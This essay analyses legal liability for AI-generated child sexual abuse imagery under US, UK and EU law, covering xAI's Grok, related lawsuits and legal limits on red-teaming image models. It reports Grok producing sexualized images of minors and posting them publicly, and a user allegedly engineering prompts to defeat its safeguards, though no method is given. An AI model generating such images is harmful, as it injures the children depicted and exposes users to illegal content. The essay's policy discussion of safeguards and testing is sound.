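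The Court had upheld an earlier ban because making and circulating photographs of abuse harms real children. It reasoned that an image made without any child "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The new ban also covered films in which adults play teenagers, although the earlier decision had suggested that a director could use an adult who looked younger. The Court did not consider altered pictures of real children, because nobody in the case had challenged that part of the law. It assumed, without deciding, that apparent age could help to make a picture obscene.

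Congress responded in 2003 with narrower wording that covers a computer-generated image "indistinguishable" from one of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. It also added the defence that no actual minor was used. Text-to-image models came much later, and Congress did not specify whether training a model on photographs of real children counts as "using" them.

The defence is narrower than it looks. DiResta and Szóka (2026) explain in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* that the First Amendment protects images of invented children only if they are not obscene, and that sexually explicit ones would be obscene, with narrow exceptions. The U.S. Code's *Title 18, Section 1466A* (2010) makes obscene images of minors a separate offence, with the same defence for someone who has fewer than three. Telling users that all sexual images of children are illegal is therefore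 fair guidance, but it simplifies American law. Developers' policies also go further than the criminal law. DiResta and Szóka think that Grok's pictures of a 14-year-old actress in a bikini probably did not qualify as CSAM, although xAI's policy forbids the sexualization of children.

British law relies much more heavily on appearance. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, a realistic computer-made image counts as showing a child if that is the predominant impression it conveys, even if some of the physical features are adult. An indecent picture of a woman the user described as 25 could therefore be illegal if she looks 16. This test is similar to the American wording that the Supreme Court rejected and to the advertising rule about drinkers who "seem to be" under 25.

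British law applies a strict test to the picture but takes into account what the user knew and requested. In *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that a person "makes" an indecent image of a child only through a deliberate act, knowing that the result is, or is likely to be, such an image. A harmless prompt should not meet that standard. For possession, the Criminal Justice Act 1988 provides a defence for someone who was sent an image without requesting it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. This defence has no three-image limit. It is less clear how it applies to a user who requested a different picture.

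The European Union's newest rule applies to AI systems and the companies behind them. Three new provisions of the AI Act apply from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. They come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the EU published in July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed in May that companies may not put a system on the EU market for the purpose of creating CSAM or non-consensual intimate images, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent their creation.

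The requirement for safety measures works well for accidental outputs, because a company can lack reasonable safeguards regardless of what its users ask for. Much will depend on what regulators consider reasonable. A company that checks every finished picture and misses one in a million would have a much better case than a company that checks only prompts.

### Blaming the person who typed the prompt

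On 3 January 2026, after nearly a week of criticism of Grok's images, X's safety team told users that it removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) quotes the team's warning that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it.

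The comparison with an uploader is fair for people who asked Grok to undress a child in a photograph, but it works badly for an honest user. An uploader can look at the file beforehand, while someone who types a prompt sees the picture only after the model has made it. On X, the @grok account could post that picture publicly in reply, as KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes. A user whose harmless request went wrong would see the result at the same time as everyone else, in another account's post.

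The objection rests on Georges's point that users with good intent can still receive bad content. X's statement allows for this if "to make illegal content" describes the user's purpose. If the phrase describes only the result, X was threatening to punish people for the mistakes of xAI, its parent company. X did not make clear which it meant.

Elon Musk, who owns both companies, also gave explanations that do not blame ordinary users. According to DiResta and Szóka, he said on 14 January that he was not aware of any naked underage images from Grok. He blamed "adversarial hacking" and promised that the company would fix the bug immediately if anything unexpected happened. Honest users can also trigger a bug that attackers exploit, and only the developer can fix it.

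A user who accidentally receives child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may even be a victim. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, argued in a case against Pornhub's parent company that accidental exposure to CSAM harms adults. DiResta and Szóka suggest that the agency could use a similar argument against X. But they caution that the Pornhub case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the theory, and that heavy penalties for every missed image would push companies to remove lawful material.

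In July 2026 xAI, renamed SpaceXAI that month, sued a South Carolina man whom police had already arrested. It alleges that he engineered prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards and generate CSAM, and it wants damages and a permanent ban on his use of its services. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that this is understood to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over its own system's output.

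xAI also argues that its terms of service require him to cover what it loses in lawsuits by his alleged victims. Its complaint, which Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes, says that the company draws a "bright line" against illegal use. As evidence of enforcement, xAI lists 52,222 account suspensions, 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and at least 244 arrests in 2026. Those totals do not separate users who sought illegal material from users who received it unexpectedly.

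Techdirt objects that xAI is suing someone for using a tool in a way the company had enabled. This objection is stronger for an honest user than for the man in this case. If he did work around the safeguards, he intended the result, so a ruling against him would not show that a company can pass the cost of an accidental output on to the user.

### The class action against xAI and Stability AI

Three young women and girls from Tennessee take the opposite position to xAI. In Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in a California federal court on 16 March, they allege that a man they knew used xAI's technology to turn their photographs into CSAM. They accuse xAI of knowingly producing, distributing and possessing the images, and of selling a defective product.

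The complaint cites Grok's "good intent" rule about "teenage" and "girl" as evidence that xAI designed the model to be permissive. The rule is weak evidence of what caused these particular images. As with the edits on X, the man allegedly supplied photographs of real girls, so no age word was ambiguous. He also did not use Grok or X, according to Michigan Public's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026). The plaintiffs say he used another company's app that ran on xAI's model, so Grok's system prompt may not have been involved. The rule could still help the plaintiffs show how xAI weighed the risks.

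They also allege that an image model able to make sexual pictures of adults cannot be kept from making them of children, so the only safe design is one that bans all sexual images. Research gives them some support, since removing children from training data made misuse harder but still possible. But "cannot" is a strong claim, and a company can also block a picture after the model generates it.

The plaintiffs allege that xAI used none of the industry's standard safeguards, which they say include system prompt instructions, but in the same complaint they acknowledge that Grok apparently had an instruction against CSAM. xAI's model cards also describe input filters for such requests. Evidence would be needed to determine whether these measures were adequate.

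Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that on 14 July 2026 two more women joined the suit and Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, became a defendant. The amended complaint alleges that the app in the Tennessee case relied on Stability AI's image tools, so the court may have to establish what each company's technology contributed. Stability AI releases models that people can download and alter, and it generally cannot see what they request. The plaintiffs say it could have restricted its recent models and chose not to. The company called any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong" and said it has robust safeguards.

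xAI did not comment to Michigan Public on either version of the suit. Its case against the South Carolina man is the clearest public statement of its position, which is that it forbids such material and that the people who make it should pay. It may also try to rely on Section 230, a US law that protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, identifies the Tennessee case as a possible test of that law.

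DiResta and Szóka argue that Section 230 does not protect a company that helps develop the content, as Grok does when it alters a picture. The plaintiffs similarly call each image the model's own creation, because the user controls nothing after the prompt. This argument would be strongest for a harmless prompt. A user who asks Grok to undress someone supplies the illegal idea, but if a user asks for a swimming school advertisement, anything illegal in the result comes from the model.

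Some of the plaintiffs' claims would also fit accidental outputs better than others. The federal CSAM claims require knowledge, and a company can know that its model sometimes makes such pictures without knowing about a particular one. A strict liability claim for defective design does not depend on whether the company knew about that picture. But it would need a plaintiff, and a picture of an invented child has no real victim, so the plaintiff might have to be the user who received it.

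The rulings reported by September 2026 came in a different suit, in which four people say that Grok made sexualized images of them. These rulings were procedural and did not decide who is responsible for the images. xAI asked the judge to move the case to Texas, the venue X's terms set for users' lawsuits, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. The judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, and let the plaintiffs keep using pseudonyms, KQED reports.

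In another proposed class action, a survivor of childhood abuse alleged in August 2026 that xAI had trained Grok on images of that abuse, according to the Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026). If a court found this to be true, it would matter for harmless prompts too, because a model draws on its training images to fill in details that a request leaves out.

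### When testing is itself a crime

Courts and regulators could more easily judge a company's safeguards if they knew how often harmless prompts produce CSAM. Legal and ethical limits have kept researchers, including Wolfe and colleagues, from examining these images directly.

The American defence for fewer than three images is of little use to them. Suppose a model produces a prohibited picture once in every 1,000 harmless prompts. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a researcher would need about 3,000 pictures:

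$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

A test of that size would produce three prohibited pictures on average, with a 58% chance of three or more, which is too many for the defence to apply. Using software to examine the pictures would spare the researcher from seeing them, but the files would still exist. A court might also doubt that someone who set out to find such pictures possessed them unknowingly.

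Developers face the same problem when they "red-team" a model, which means deliberately trying to make it fail. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wrote in the *New York Times* in January 2026 that current law does not adequately separate well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this deters companies from testing. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes the passage. Industry guidance does not solve the problem. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* recommends realistic tests, but only within legal limits.

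Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a narrow safe harbour, a rule that protects testers from prosecution if they meet certain conditions. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that Arkansas and some other states already exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws. These exemptions do not protect against federal charges, so a company that does this testing in Arkansas still takes a risk. Federal immunity was still only a recommendation to Congress in January 2026, when DiResta and Szóka endorsed it and proposed extending it to outside auditors.

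The limits matter because a broad exemption for testing would give any offender an excuse. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize selected AI developers and child-protection organizations to test whether models can produce CSAM.

An exemption for adversarial testing could still leave out tests for accidental outputs. Red-teamers write prompts designed to break a model, whereas measuring the risk to honest users means sending thousands of ordinary requests and counting how many produce prohibited content. Lawmakers who want that risk measured would need to make sure the exemption covers harmless prompts too.
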